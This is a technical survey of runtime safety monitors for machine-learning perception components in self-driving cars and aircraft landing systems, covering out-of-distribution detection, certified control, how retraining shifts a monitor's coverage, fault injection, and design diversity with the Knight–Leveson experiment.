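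Even a perfect detector of unusual inputs would reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones. Examples of both come from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. A network still recognised a cat in a photograph brightened by a factor of 4, although its accuracy on images altered in this way had dropped from 94% to 38%. The detector would reject that correct answer because the photograph had been altered. The same network labelled an unaltered photograph of a frog as a ship, and the detector would accept that wrong answer because the photograph came from the ordinary test set.

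It is also unclear how different an input must be to count as unusual. At a brightness factor of 2, the network was still right about 80% of the time, and nothing in the data determines whether such images are in or out of distribution. It is much clearer whether an output is wrong, at least when someone has labelled the data.

To measure the difference, Guérin and colleagues paired two network designs with three image collections, each with nine kinds of unusual data, to make 54 scenarios. They simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which rejects every unusual image and accepts every ordinary one. When the unusual images showed objects from new classes, the detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most scenarios. It missed more when the images were blurred or otherwise altered, or manipulated by an attacker.

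The share of errors that an out-of-distribution detector misses also depends on how common unusual inputs are. Suppose a classifier mislabels 6% of ordinary images and, inevitably, every image of a new class. If half of 10,000 images show new classes, the classifier makes 5,300 errors, and a perfect detector misses the 300 on ordinary images, or about 6% of all errors. If only 1% show new classes, the classifier makes 694 errors and the detector misses 594, or 86%. A system that operates almost entirely in familiar conditions may therefore gain little from even a perfect detector of unusual inputs.

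The choice of target also changes which monitor looks best. When Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors across the 54 scenarios, a box monitor clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at recognising unusual inputs. They also improved a simple box monitor by leaving out the training images that the network had misclassified, since these tend to be outliers that make the boxes too large. Average coverage rose from 75% to 77%, while about 68% of rejections were still correct.

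Li and colleagues argue that the usual methods for detecting unusual inputs actually measure something else. Methods based on activations measure whether the network represents an input in an unusual way, and methods based on confidence measure whether the network's scores clearly favour one known class. A classifier that separates cats from dogs can confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other if the aeroplane happens to have a feature that distinguishes the two animals. The researchers tested 14 image models with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, and the confidence-based checks also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

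The common remedies helped only partly. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an "anything else" class. It put bottles and cans in that class but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups. Training a network to give low-confidence predictions on a large set of outside images improved detection on most of their tests, but it cut accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%. Larger models learned more useful features, but even the largest had an error of over 5% that no method based on its features could remove.

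Making a component robust to a condition conflicts with using that component to detect the condition. Engineers want a pedestrian detector to work in light fog, so they train it to respond to a foggy image much as it would to a clear one. The better they succeed, the less its activations and scores reveal about the fog.

These two papers do not fully agree on what counts as a monitor's mistake. Li and colleagues criticise confidence scores for being low on images that contain several objects, because such images are not unusual. For Guérin and colleagues, an alarm on one of those images would be useful if the label was wrong. Both standards count a confident wrong label on an unfamiliar object as a failure. Guérin and colleagues' standard is better for safety, because the braking software acts on the output, and a wrong output is no less dangerous when the input is familiar.

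### A landing system with three monitors

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors into those that check the operating domain, those that check whether an input resembles the training data, and those that look for signs of an error in the model's activations or outputs. The last group has four branches, which use activations, confidence scores, other estimates of uncertainty, and consistency. Many methods presented as out-of-distribution detectors belong to this group, because activations mix information about the input and how the model processed it.

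The researchers tested one monitor of each type on a neural network that finds the runway in images of a landing approach. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway or if the overlap between its box and the true box was less than 70% of the total area the two boxes covered. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the test images.

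The operating-domain monitor checked six values for the aircraft's position and attitude, such as a roll angle within 10 degrees of level. The input monitor checked each image's brightness, saturation, number of edges and entropy (a measure of how varied its pixels are), and rejected values at the extremes of the training data. The third was a box monitor on the network's last layer. The paper gives caught errors and false alarms as shares of all images, which are converted in the table to coverage and false-alarm rates.

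| Monitors in use | Images rejected | Coverage | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | 21% | 23% | 20% |
| Input | 19% | 20% | 19% |
| Box monitor | 11% | 20% | 8% |
| Operating domain and input | 35% | 37% | 34% |
| Operating domain and box monitor | 28% | 37% | 25% |
| Input and box monitor | 27% | 35% | 25% |
| All three | 41% | 48% | 39% |

The first two columns of figures suggest that only the box monitor did much better than rejecting images at random. It caught nearly twice as many errors as random rejection would. The operating-domain monitor rejected 21% of the images and caught 23% of the errors, when random rejection would have caught about 21%. The input monitor was also hardly better than chance. All three together rejected 41% of the images to catch 48% of the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because the combined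 gains come close to the sum of the individual ones, but monitors that rejected images at random and independently of one another would also produce gains that nearly add up.

This somewhat underrates the operating-domain monitor, which is meant to stop the system from operating in conditions it was not designed for. Rejecting an approach in such conditions may be right even if the network finds the runway.

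A second experiment tested the monitors on images corrupted with blur, fog, noise and other effects at three levels of severity. With light noise, the network was wrong on 32% of images and the input monitor caught every error, but only because it rejected 99.8% of all images. With medium frosted blur, the input monitor caught 16% of the errors. The box monitor did badly in heavy noise, where it caught 6% of the errors and rejected 46% of the correct outputs. This is probably because it examines the activations behind each runway box the network draws, so it has nothing to examine if noise makes the network draw no box.

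The test used single synthetic images, and the operating-domain monitor had no weather data. Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate their categories, so better ones may well exist. They consider the loss of availability too great for safety-critical systems, and the figures support that judgment.

### FAME: checking outputs against a timed rule

Yang and Wang report a much higher figure for their consistency-based monitor, FAME. They wrote the requirement for pedestrians within 30 metres as a formula in signal temporal logic, a mathematical language for rules about how measurements change over time. A tool translated the formula into a small program that checks the detector's outputs. The program counts how many recent frames met the confidence threshold of 0.8. If 90% of the last 20 frames must pass, for example, a third failure among them raises the alarm. The monitor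 used less than 0.1% as much processor time as the detector.

In the 100 difficult scenes, the monitor caught 29 of the 31 silent failures, a coverage of 93.5%. Because there were so few failures, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 79% to 99%. In another 100 scenes with clear visibility and normal traffic, the monitor raised no false alarms. Yang and Wang calculate that this result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6% in such scenes.

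The main weakness is that the researchers counted a failure only when the detector's output broke the same rule that the monitor checked. The 93.5% is therefore the share of rule violations that the monitor caught, which could differ a lot from the share of all dangerous detector errors it would catch. The experiment also covered only one detector, one kind of rule and one simulator.

To catch the two pedestrians the monitor missed, Yang and Wang propose a new rule that the detector must never label a real pedestrian as a statue. A program can check this in a simulator, where it can look up which objects are pedestrians, but a monitor on a road does not have that information. If it did, the car would not need the detector. A usable rule would have to refer to something measurable, such as whether a "statue" moves, and that check would still miss a pedestrian who is standing still.

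### Why rare errors produce mostly false alarms

Even a good monitor can produce alarms that are nearly all false, because correct decisions vastly outnumber errors. Suppose a component makes one error in 10,000 decisions, and its monitor catches 95% of errors but also flags 1% of correct decisions. In a million decisions, the monitor catches 95 of the 100 errors and raises 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms point to an error.

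In general, for an error rate p, coverage c and false-alarm rate f, the number of false alarms per true alarm is

f(1 − p) / (cp)

Raising coverage from 95% to 100% reduces the ratio of false to true alarms only from 105 to 100, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% reduces it to about 10.5. For half of all alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 10,500. Improving the component raises the ratio, because a component that errs half as often produces half as many true alarms and almost the same number of false ones.

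At ten decisions a second, the monitor in this example would raise about 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. A car that braked each time would be unusable and probably dangerous. If successive frames were independent, requiring three alarms in a row would reduce the false-alarm rate from one in a hundred to one in a million. The actual reduction is smaller because a shadow that causes a false alarm in one frame is usually still there in the next. Waiting for two extra frames also delays the response by 0.2 seconds.

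The same formula shows that false alarms could far outnumber true ones in both applications if errors were rare. In the landing experiment, the network was wrong often enough that 24% of the combined alarms from the three monitors were true. With the same coverage and false-alarm rate but only one error in 10,000 images, there would be about 8,100 false alarms for each true one. For FAME, suppose that one ordinary drive in 10,000 contained a dangerous failure and that each drive counted as one test scene. A false-alarm rate of 3.6%, which the test does not rule out, would then mean about 385 false alarms for each true one. The real ratio may be far lower, but 100 scenes are too few to show it.

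### Classifiers that reject their own outputs

A different approach is to change what the component may output. Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli (2023) proposed SPROUT, a software wrapper around a classifier that blocks any output it flags as probably wrong. The wrapper turns a wrong answer into a missing one without correcting it, which brings the classifier closer to being fail-silent.

SPROUT uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs. It computes several measures of uncertainty and combines them into a single decision to accept or reject the output. Possible measures include the entropy of the class scores (high when the scores are spread evenly), the distance from the input to the nearest training examples, and whether the label changes when the input changes slightly. Several measures are more likely than one to catch an error, since an input that gets a confident score may still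 lie far from every training example.

*Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) tests the wrapper on 35 image and tabular datasets with more than 20 classifiers, and reports that it consistently rejected a significant portion of the wrong answers, and all of them in some cases. The paper distinguishes three reasons to reject an output: the classifier has made an ordinary mistake, the input is of an unknown kind, or someone has forged the input. Overconfidence on unknown inputs remains an open problem, because researchers have tested most uncertainty measures only on data that resemble the training data.

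Engineers can also train a classifier to learn its classes and a rule for rejecting inputs at the same time. Ferreira and colleagues note that this can improve performance on a specific task, but changing the rejection rule then requires retraining the whole model. With a wrapper, a safety team can develop the rejection rule for a classifier that someone else trained.

The best design depends on how many rejections, or missing answers, the system can tolerate. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) compares nine designs and recommends screening the inputs if the system can cope with more rejections. If accuracy matters most, it recommends *recovery blocks*, in which another classifier attempts an answer when a check rejects the previous one. In the paper's example, a car that is unsure about a road sign consults its GPS data or alerts the driver.

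Rejection works better for a classifier that must give one answer for each input, such as the meaning of a road sign, than for a detector. When a detector misses a pedestrian, there is no label to reject. If it finds the pedestrian but has low confidence, deleting the box would make the road appear clear. A wrapper for a detector would have to reject the whole frame, or replace the label with "unknown obstacle", so that the car slows down.

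### Certified control: evidence that the road is clear

Certified control requires the controller to show that its actions are safe. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) says that a monitor for a self-driving car should be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary, and protect the car in a wide range of conditions. It argues that a monitor with its own perception cannot meet all three requirements. In snow, for example, a simple lidar monitor that stops the car for any nearby reflection would stop it for snowflakes. If the monitor ignored reflections that make up less than 10% of the view, it could miss a motorcycle. Telling snow from obstacles takes a more complex algorithm, which is hard to verify.

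Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. One design uses this by having the main controller do the difficult perception and then send the monitor a *certificate*, which contains the proposed action and the sensor readings that show it is safe. The lidar signs its readings cryptographically, so the controller can choose which readings to include but cannot invent or alter any.

In the snow example, the controller treats lidar points with few neighbours as snowflakes and leaves them out. The monitor then checks that every remaining point is at least the car's stopping distance away, that the points extend across the full width and height of the lane, and that the gaps between them do not exceed a set size. Each point is physical evidence of a clear line from the lidar to the place where the beam was reflected. If the points are dense enough, no obstacle that is both wider and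 taller than the permitted gaps can be within the stopping distance.

Suppose the controller misclassifies a fallen branch as snow and omits the branch's points from the certificate. This leaves a gap where the branch is, so the certificate fails the gap check and the monitor blocks the action. The otherwise silent error becomes observable because, as with the track circuit, permission to proceed depends on positive evidence that the way is clear.

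Jackson and colleagues tested the design on a car at one-tenth scale, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches. The monitor accepted certificates when the road behind the confetti was clear. When they altered the controller so that it wrongly filtered out the cables, the monitor rejected the certificate. The monitor had 32 lines of code, which the researchers proved correct by hand, and the controller had 2,162. These figures somewhat overstate the design's advantage, since 2,064 of the controller's lines belonged to two general-purpose libraries.

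The guarantee covers only obstacles above a minimum size, which grows with distance. Lidar beams 2 degrees apart vertically are about 1.8 metres apart at 52 metres, the braking distance from 90 km/h in the earlier example, so most pedestrians could stand between them. The monitor also cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same shape, and it depends on the lidar working correctly. If the controller fails to assemble a good certificate, the car will stop even on a clear road, which is a hazard in fast traffic.

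The snow-filtering controller contained no machine learning, so the experiment demonstrates the checking method but does not show that a learned component can supply good certificates. The researchers also built certificates for camera-based lane detection, but had not formally verified the monitors that check them. Certified control assumes that designers can state what evidence would justify an action. This is difficult when a single network turns camera images directly into steering commands, because the network has no separate step that identifies obstacles or clear road.

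## Why a monitor must be judged together with the component it watches

A monitor's coverage depends on which failures the component produces. The same monitor can catch nearly all of one component's failures but few of another's. Retraining a component can therefore change its monitor's coverage, even if the monitor stays the same.

*Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) uses the example of a program that calculates the sine of a positive number x to within 5%. A simple checker raises an alarm if the result is greater than 1 or clearly greater than x. Suppose a bug makes the program return 1.2 when x is 1.5. The checker catches this error every time, so its coverage is 100%. If a different bug makes the program return 0.5, about half the correct value, the checker never catches it, and its coverage is zero. Stating the checker's coverage therefore requires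 knowing or assuming which program it is paired with.

### The joint failure formula

Engineers can calculate the chance of an unhandled failure, meaning one that the component makes and the monitor misses, by sorting failures into kinds:

P(unhandled failure) = Σ rᵢmᵢ

A demand is one occasion on which the component has to give a correct answer. Here rᵢ is the share of demands on which the component fails in way i, and mᵢ is the probability that the monitor misses such a failure. Coverage is 1 − Σrᵢmᵢ/Σrᵢ, so it depends on the component's failure rates as well as the monitor's misses. Popov and Strigini write the same sum over individual inputs and outputs. At that level, a given monitor either catches an error or does not, so any mᵢ between 0 and 1 is an average over different cases.

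Suppose a pedestrian detector has a monitor that tracks objects from frame to frame, and each encounter with a pedestrian counts as one demand. On 1 in 1,000 demands, the detector loses a pedestrian it had already found. Because the track breaks off, the monitor misses only 1% of these failures. On 1 in 10,000 demands, the detector never finds the pedestrian. The monitor then has only weaker clues, such as image brightness, and misses half of these failures. Retraining cuts the rate of lost pedestrians to 1 in 10,000 but raises the rate of pedestrians never found to 1.5 in 10,000.

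| Per 100,000 demands | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians lost (monitor misses 1%) | 100 | 10 |
| Pedestrians never found (monitor misses 50%) | 10 | 15 |
| All failures of the detector | 110 | 25 |
| Unhandled failures | 6 | 7.6 |
| Coverage | 95% | 70% |

The detector now fails less than a quarter as often, yet unhandled failures have risen by more than a quarter. Multiplying the new failure rate by the monitor's old miss rate would predict 1.4 unhandled failures per 100,000 demands, less than a fifth of the real number. Even a small rise in the number of pedestrians never found, from 10 to 11.8, would have cancelled the benefit of retraining and kept unhandled failures at 6, despite the 90% cut in lost pedestrians.

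Coverage can also fall when the system becomes safer. If retraining had left the number of pedestrians never found at 10, coverage would still have dropped to about 75%, but unhandled failures would have fallen from 6 to 5.1. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes measures that separate these effects. *Safety gain* measures the benefit of the monitor, *residual hazard* the danger that remains when it is used, and *availability cost* the performance lost by using it. If every failure counts equally, retraining in the example reduces the safety gain from 104 to 17.4 caught failures per 100,000 demands and raises the residual hazard from 6 to 7.6. Residual hazard is the figure to compare when deciding whether the new version is safer.

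Averaging coverage over driving time instead of over failures leads to a similar mistake. Suppose a car spends 90% of its time on ordinary roads, where the detector fails on 1 in 10,000 demands and the monitor catches 99% of failures. It spends the other 10% in night-time roadworks, where the detector fails on 1 in 1,000 demands and the monitor catches half. Average coverage over time is 94%, but more than half of the failures happen in the roadworks, so the monitor catches only 73% of all failures. Popov and Strigini give the exact correction:

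P(unhandled failure) = p̄(1 − c̄) − cov(p, c)

In this formula, p̄ is the average failure rate and c̄ is the average coverage over all demands. The last term is the covariance between failure rate and coverage, which is negative when the component fails more often where the monitor is weak. Engineers usually do not know its sign, so they cannot tell whether leaving it out makes the estimate too high or too low. The same difficulty affects redundant channels, whose failures may coincide, but Popov and Strigini observe that engineers scrutinise checkers much less than they do redundant channels.

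This is consistent with the guarantee by Wan and colleagues, which holds for any learned component behind the checker because it relies on a limit on the checker's errors for every command. If no mᵢ exceeds some value m, the rate of unhandled failures cannot exceed m times the component's failure rate, however retraining redistributes the failures. In the pedestrian example, m is 50%, so the limit after retraining is 12.5 per 100,000, which is weak but valid. An average coverage of 95% provides no such limit.

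### An experiment with five stages of training

Developers who often retrain a component would like to measure the monitor's coverage once, re-measure only the component's failure rate after each change, and multiply that rate by the share of failures the monitor misses. This takes much less testing than measuring the whole system's accident rate. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to test whether this shortcut is sound.

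Their controller was a single neural network that turned sensor data directly into driving commands. It was trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards, and the researchers saved it at five stages of training, C1 to C5. The monitor used no machine learning and stayed the same throughout. It estimated the distance and relative speed of objects ahead from two successive lidar measurements, and triggered emergency braking when the car came too close to stop safely.

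Each version of the controller drove the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points, four traffic levels and four random variations. The default level had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the others doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both. A trip ended at the destination or at the first crash. The researchers then replayed each trip with the monitor switched on, using the recorded commands. They let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash, because a false alarm earlier in the trip might have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard that caused the crash. They counted alerts before those two seconds as false alarms. Coverage was the share of crashes that the monitor prevented.

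The clearest contrast is between C2 and C5, the two versions with the fewest crashes when driving without the monitor.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, C2 → C5 | Coverage, C2 → C5 | Crashes per km with monitor, C2 → C5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Pedestrians doubled | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Vehicles doubled | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
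| Both doubled | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

Without the monitor, C5 crashed less often than C2 at every traffic level, by 31% on average, but with the monitor it crashed more often at every level, by 13% on average. C5's extra training had mostly removed crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway, and the monitor was less able to prevent those that remained. Using C2's coverage and C5's crash rate without the monitor, the shortcut predicts 0.107 crashes per kilometre, which is 39% below the measured rate of 0.174.

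With the monitor on, further training made the car safer in some cases and more dangerous in others. The car averaged 0.256 crashes per kilometre at C1, well above the rate at C5. The last step, from C4 to C5, made it safer at all four levels even though coverage fell at each. From C3 to C4, with doubled pedestrians, the controller's own crash rate fell from 0.68 to 0.64 while the monitored car's rate rose from 0.204 to 0.218. With doubled vehicles, the same step made the controller slightly worse but the monitored car slightly safer.

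Some of these differences may be due to chance. Terrosi and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and each traffic level had 600 trips with at most one crash per trip. With that many trips, the fall in coverage of 14 to 19 percentage points between C2 and C5 is very unlikely to be chance, but the 4% rise in the car's crash rate in default traffic easily could be. The evidence that coverage depends on the controller is therefore stronger than the evidence that better controllers made the car less safe.

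The simulated car was also far from roadworthy, since even C5 crashed about once every 2.4 kilometres without the monitor. Terrosi and colleagues present their results as proof that the effect can occur and make no claim about how common it is in real vehicles. The study covers one monitor and one series of training stages, and counts a scrape against a fence the same as a collision with pedestrians. It also excludes crashes caused by the monitor. In traffic, a controller that became better at driving could reduce safety if it learned bold manoeuvres that it completed safely but that made the monitor brake hard, causing the car behind to hit it.

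No replication seems to have appeared, though later research often evaluates a monitor against the errors of a particular model. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) defines a good monitor as one that rejects the classifier's incorrect predictions and accepts its correct ones. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the three measures of safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost to a perception component and its monitor as a pair. Dario and colleagues did the same for their runway detector in 2026, but they trained the detector only once, so their results do not show how retraining would change which of its errors the monitors catch.

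Terrosi and colleagues ask whether using the monitor's alarms in training would make the loss of coverage worse. It plausibly would. If developers collect new training examples from cases that raised an alarm, the component improves where the monitor already works, but missed failures contribute no examples. Training a language model against its own monitor raises a related concern.

According to Popov and Strigini, only one type of improvement to a component is certain to help regardless of what the monitor does: the new version is correct on some inputs where the old one failed, and doesn't fail on any input where the old one was correct. A programmer who fixes a bug can sometimes argue from the code that the fix meets this condition, although a fix can also introduce a new bug that the monitor misses. Retraining can change a neural network's response to any input, so developers can check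 the condition only on the inputs they test. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers must test the component and monitor together after every change to the component, which costs much more than testing them separately.

### When the monitor itself fails silently

A monitor that only raises alarms is silent when the component works well, but also when the monitor's own processor has crashed or its sensor cable has come loose. Safety engineers call such a fault *latent* because it has no visible effect until the component fails and no alarm follows. A driver who has seen no warning for months therefore cannot tell whether the component has been working well or the monitor has failed.

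Designers can make some of these faults visible by requiring the monitor to give positive approval, much as a railway signal needs a current to show "proceed". In the commander and monitor design by Mehmed and colleagues, a checker that stops running forwards no trajectories, so the backup system takes over. A monitor that only raises alarms can send a regular "still working" message, and a timer can trigger the fallback when the messages stop. These measures catch a monitor that has stopped running, but not one that keeps approving because its lidar keeps repeating an old measurement or because someone set its threshold wrongly.

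For such faults, engineers test the monitor periodically by giving it a case that should raise an alarm. Suppose the monitor fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, and a test every T hours finds any fault, which technicians then repair at once. The probability of a failure between two tests is about λT, as long as that number is small. A failure is equally likely at any time in the interval, so the monitor stays dead for T/2 hours on average until the next test. The average share of time for which it is dead, its *unavailability*, is therefore

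λT × (T/2) / T = λT/2

If a monitor has a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and is tested every 1,000 hours, its average unavailability is 0.005, or about 44 hours a year in continuous operation. Testing ten times as often would cut this to about 4 hours, provided the tests do no damage and do not keep the monitor out of use for long.

This dead time limits what a good monitor can achieve. If a monitor misses 0.1% of failures while working and is unavailable 0.5% of the time, it misses about 0.6% overall, assuming that the component fails equally often whether or not the monitor is working. The dead time hardly matters for the monitor in the pedestrian example, which misses 5% of failures before retraining and 30% afterwards.

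The approximation also assumes that the test reveals every fault. Suppose it reveals 90% of them, and the rest stay hidden until a full inspection every 10,000 hours. The unavailability is then 0.9 × 0.005 for the faults that the regular test reveals, plus 0.1 × 0.05 for the others, or 0.0095. The 10% of faults that the regular test misses cause more than half of this unavailability.

### Testing with injected faults

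Engineers often run these tests by *fault injection*, in which they deliberately cause a fault and check whether the system responds. They might delete a pedestrian from the detector's output, add artificial fog to its images or disconnect a sensor. A good test covers the whole chain, from the sensor to the alarm and the fallback, since a working alarm is useless if the brakes never receive the command. On a vehicle in service, the test must also run when unexpected braking would be harmless, for example before the car moves off.

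Fault injection can give a trustworthy coverage figure when the injected faults occur in the same proportions as real ones. Popov and Strigini give the example of computer faults caused by cosmic rays. Engineers can expose a computer to stronger radiation of the same type and spatial pattern, which produces the same mix of faults more quickly. The method fails only if the radiation is so strong that new faults arrive before the system recovers from earlier ones, and engineers can measure whether that happens.

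There is usually no such argument for design faults, which include the errors a network has learned from its training data. Engineers choose which faults to inject, so they test only failures that someone has thought of. Deleting a pedestrian's box from the detector's output tests how the monitor responds, but it doesn't show how often the detector really misses people or what else is unusual about the images in which it does. Popov and Strigini point out that coverage in real use could in principle be anything from 0 to 100%, whatever the coverage measured with injected faults. They also warn against using injected faults to rank products, because the product that does best on artificial faults may do worst on real ones. They still consider the method useful for finding defects in monitors and fallbacks, and as a minimum test that every product should pass.

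The landing experiment by Dario and colleagues shows how much a monitor's measured coverage can depend on the choice of faults. Depending on how the researchers corrupted the images, the input monitor's coverage ranged from 16% to 100% and the box monitor's from 6% to 34%, compared with about 20% for each on ordinary images. An engineer who tested only with noise would have concluded that the input monitor caught every error and the box monitor almost none.

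To estimate coverage of the component's real failures, developers have to look for errors among the cases that raised no alarm. They can have people label a random sample of these cases, but this is slow when unhandled failures are rare. In the pedestrian example after retraining, reviewers would have to check about 100,000 encounters to find seven or eight that both the detector and the monitor had missed, and start again after the next retraining.

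## Redundancy, diversity and failures that coincide

Labelling cases by hand can uncover errors that a monitor missed, but only after they have happened. A second channel that does the same job as the learned component lets the system compare outputs while it is running. Engineers have long used such redundancy against hardware breakdowns. Its benefit against a learned component's mistakes depends on how often the channels are wrong about the same input.

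### Copies and shared mistakes

Suppose a car runs the same pedestrian detector on two computers, and each computer breaks down on 1 in 1,000 trips. If the breakdowns are independent, both fail on only one trip in a million. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* attributes the success of hardware redundancy to physical wear causing failures independently, and warns that the same conclusion does not follow directly for software.

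Running two copies of a detector doesn't protect against mistakes it has learned, since both copies make the same ones. When several channels fail for one shared reason, engineers call it a *common-cause failure*. Physical parts can fail this way too. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

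*N-version programming*, which dates from 1978, replaces the copies with programs that separate teams write from the same specification. The programs run in parallel, and a voter combines their results. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (Baudry and Monperrus, 2014) distinguishes random diversity, where teams simply work separately, from enforced diversity, where the project requires different algorithms or data structures.

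### Voting and disagreement

With three channels, the voter accepts any answer that at least two of them give. If each channel fails with probability p and the failures are independent, the probability that at least two fail is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

The first term covers the three ways in which exactly two channels can fail, and the second covers the failure of all three. For p = 0.001, the probability of failure is about 3 in a million, more than 300 times lower than with one channel. Voting gives no benefit at p = 0.5 and makes failure more likely above that.

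Voting also needs a definition of agreement, because two correct programs can round at different steps and produce slightly different numbers. The Airbus A310's slat and flap control system runs two programs on separate processors and, according to Knight and Leveson, disconnects if their outputs differ by more than a set threshold for longer than a set time. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals in the Gothenburg area, and the signals turned red when the programs' results differed.

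Comparing two channels can reveal a conflict but not which channel is right. Detecting the conflict was enough in both cases, because the trains could stop and the aircraft had backup procedures for its flaps. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) describes an automated golf cart that measured distances with a stereo camera and a lidar. The cart had no third channel, so its designers gave the lidar priority whenever the object detector had found a vehicle, and used the camera as a check. Such a rule settles every conflict but gives the wrong answer whenever the preferred channel is the faulty one.

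Comparing redundant channels reveals an error only if the channels disagree. Two channels that are both wrong always agree when the only possible outputs are "clear" and "blocked", but they may give different wrong answers when reading a road sign with dozens of possible meanings. A majority vote can also discard a correct answer, as when one detector finds a pedestrian and two others miss her.

### Why separate development does not produce independent failures

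Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that versions can fail together more often than chance predicts even if their developers never communicate. The reason is that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x), the *difficulty* of input x, be the probability that a version picked at random from all those that developers might produce fails on x. Two versions developed separately both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

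P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E[θ] is the average failure probability of one version, and Var(θ) is the variance of difficulty across inputs. If versions failed independently, the joint failure rate would be the first term alone. Since a variance cannot be negative, the joint failure rate is never below the independent rate, and it equals that rate only if every input is equally difficult.

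Suppose 1% of inputs cause each version to fail with probability 0.1, and the rest never cause a failure. A single version then fails on 1 input in 1,000 on average.

| Failures per million inputs | If failures were independent | With the difficult 1% |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Both of two versions | 1 | 100 |
| At least two of three | 3 | 280 |
| All three | 0.001 | 10 |

Two versions that each fail at a rate of 1 in 1,000 fail together at a rate of 1 in 10,000, whereas independent versions would fail together at a rate of 1 in a million. Two-out-of-three voting reduces failures by a factor of about 3.6, compared with more than 300 under independence. An engineer who tested each version separately could not detect this difference, because the individual failure rates are the same either way.

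Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to versions from deliberately different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Different methods can therefore fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. The covariance has the same role in Popov and Strigini's formula for a component and its monitor.

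In the example, suppose method B also has a difficult 1% of inputs, but only half of them are difficult for A. Joint failures then drop from 100 to 50 per million. The overlap would have to fall to 1% for the joint failure rate to match that of independent failures, and the covariance would be negative only below that. Such a small overlap seems unlikely for two camera networks, because a pedestrian in heavy rain at night is hard for almost any method to detect.

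*Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch, 2023) lists three conditions under which the model predicts fewer common failures: the design choices are logically unrelated, their common failures have different causes, and neither method is better overall. Both models describe averages over all the versions that might have been written, so a particular pair can do much better or worse.

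### The Knight–Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption with 27 student-written programs, nine from the University of Virginia and eighteen from the University of California, Irvine. Each program used simulated radar reflections to determine whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students all received the same specification, with 15 worked examples, and were told not to discuss the project. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before the experiment began.

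The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of inputs, but as many as eight failed on the same input. Using a statistical test, the researchers rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently, with 99% confidence. When asked which parts of the task were hardest, the students gave similar answers, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation.

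Algirdas Avižienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph objected to the experiment. They argued that 200 acceptance tests were too few and that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. In their own later experiment at UCLA, they removed 82 faults from six programs before acceptance and found only one pair of identical faults.

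In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA researchers had counted identical faults when they should have measured failures on the same input. Faults in different parts of two programs can cause both to fail on one input. They also pointed to a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities. That experiment used a method close to UCLA's, involved Kelly himself, and also found that failures were not independent.

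Their reply gives failure rates for single programs and groups of three in several experiments. The last column below is a rough calculation from the average rate for one program.

| Experiment | Test inputs | One program | Three programs | Improvement | Improvement under independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA (Kelly) | 100 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| NASA | 921,000 | 0.006 | 0.0002 | 30 times | 56 times |
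| Virginia and Irvine | 1,000,000 | 0.0007 | 0.00004 | 18 times | 480 times |

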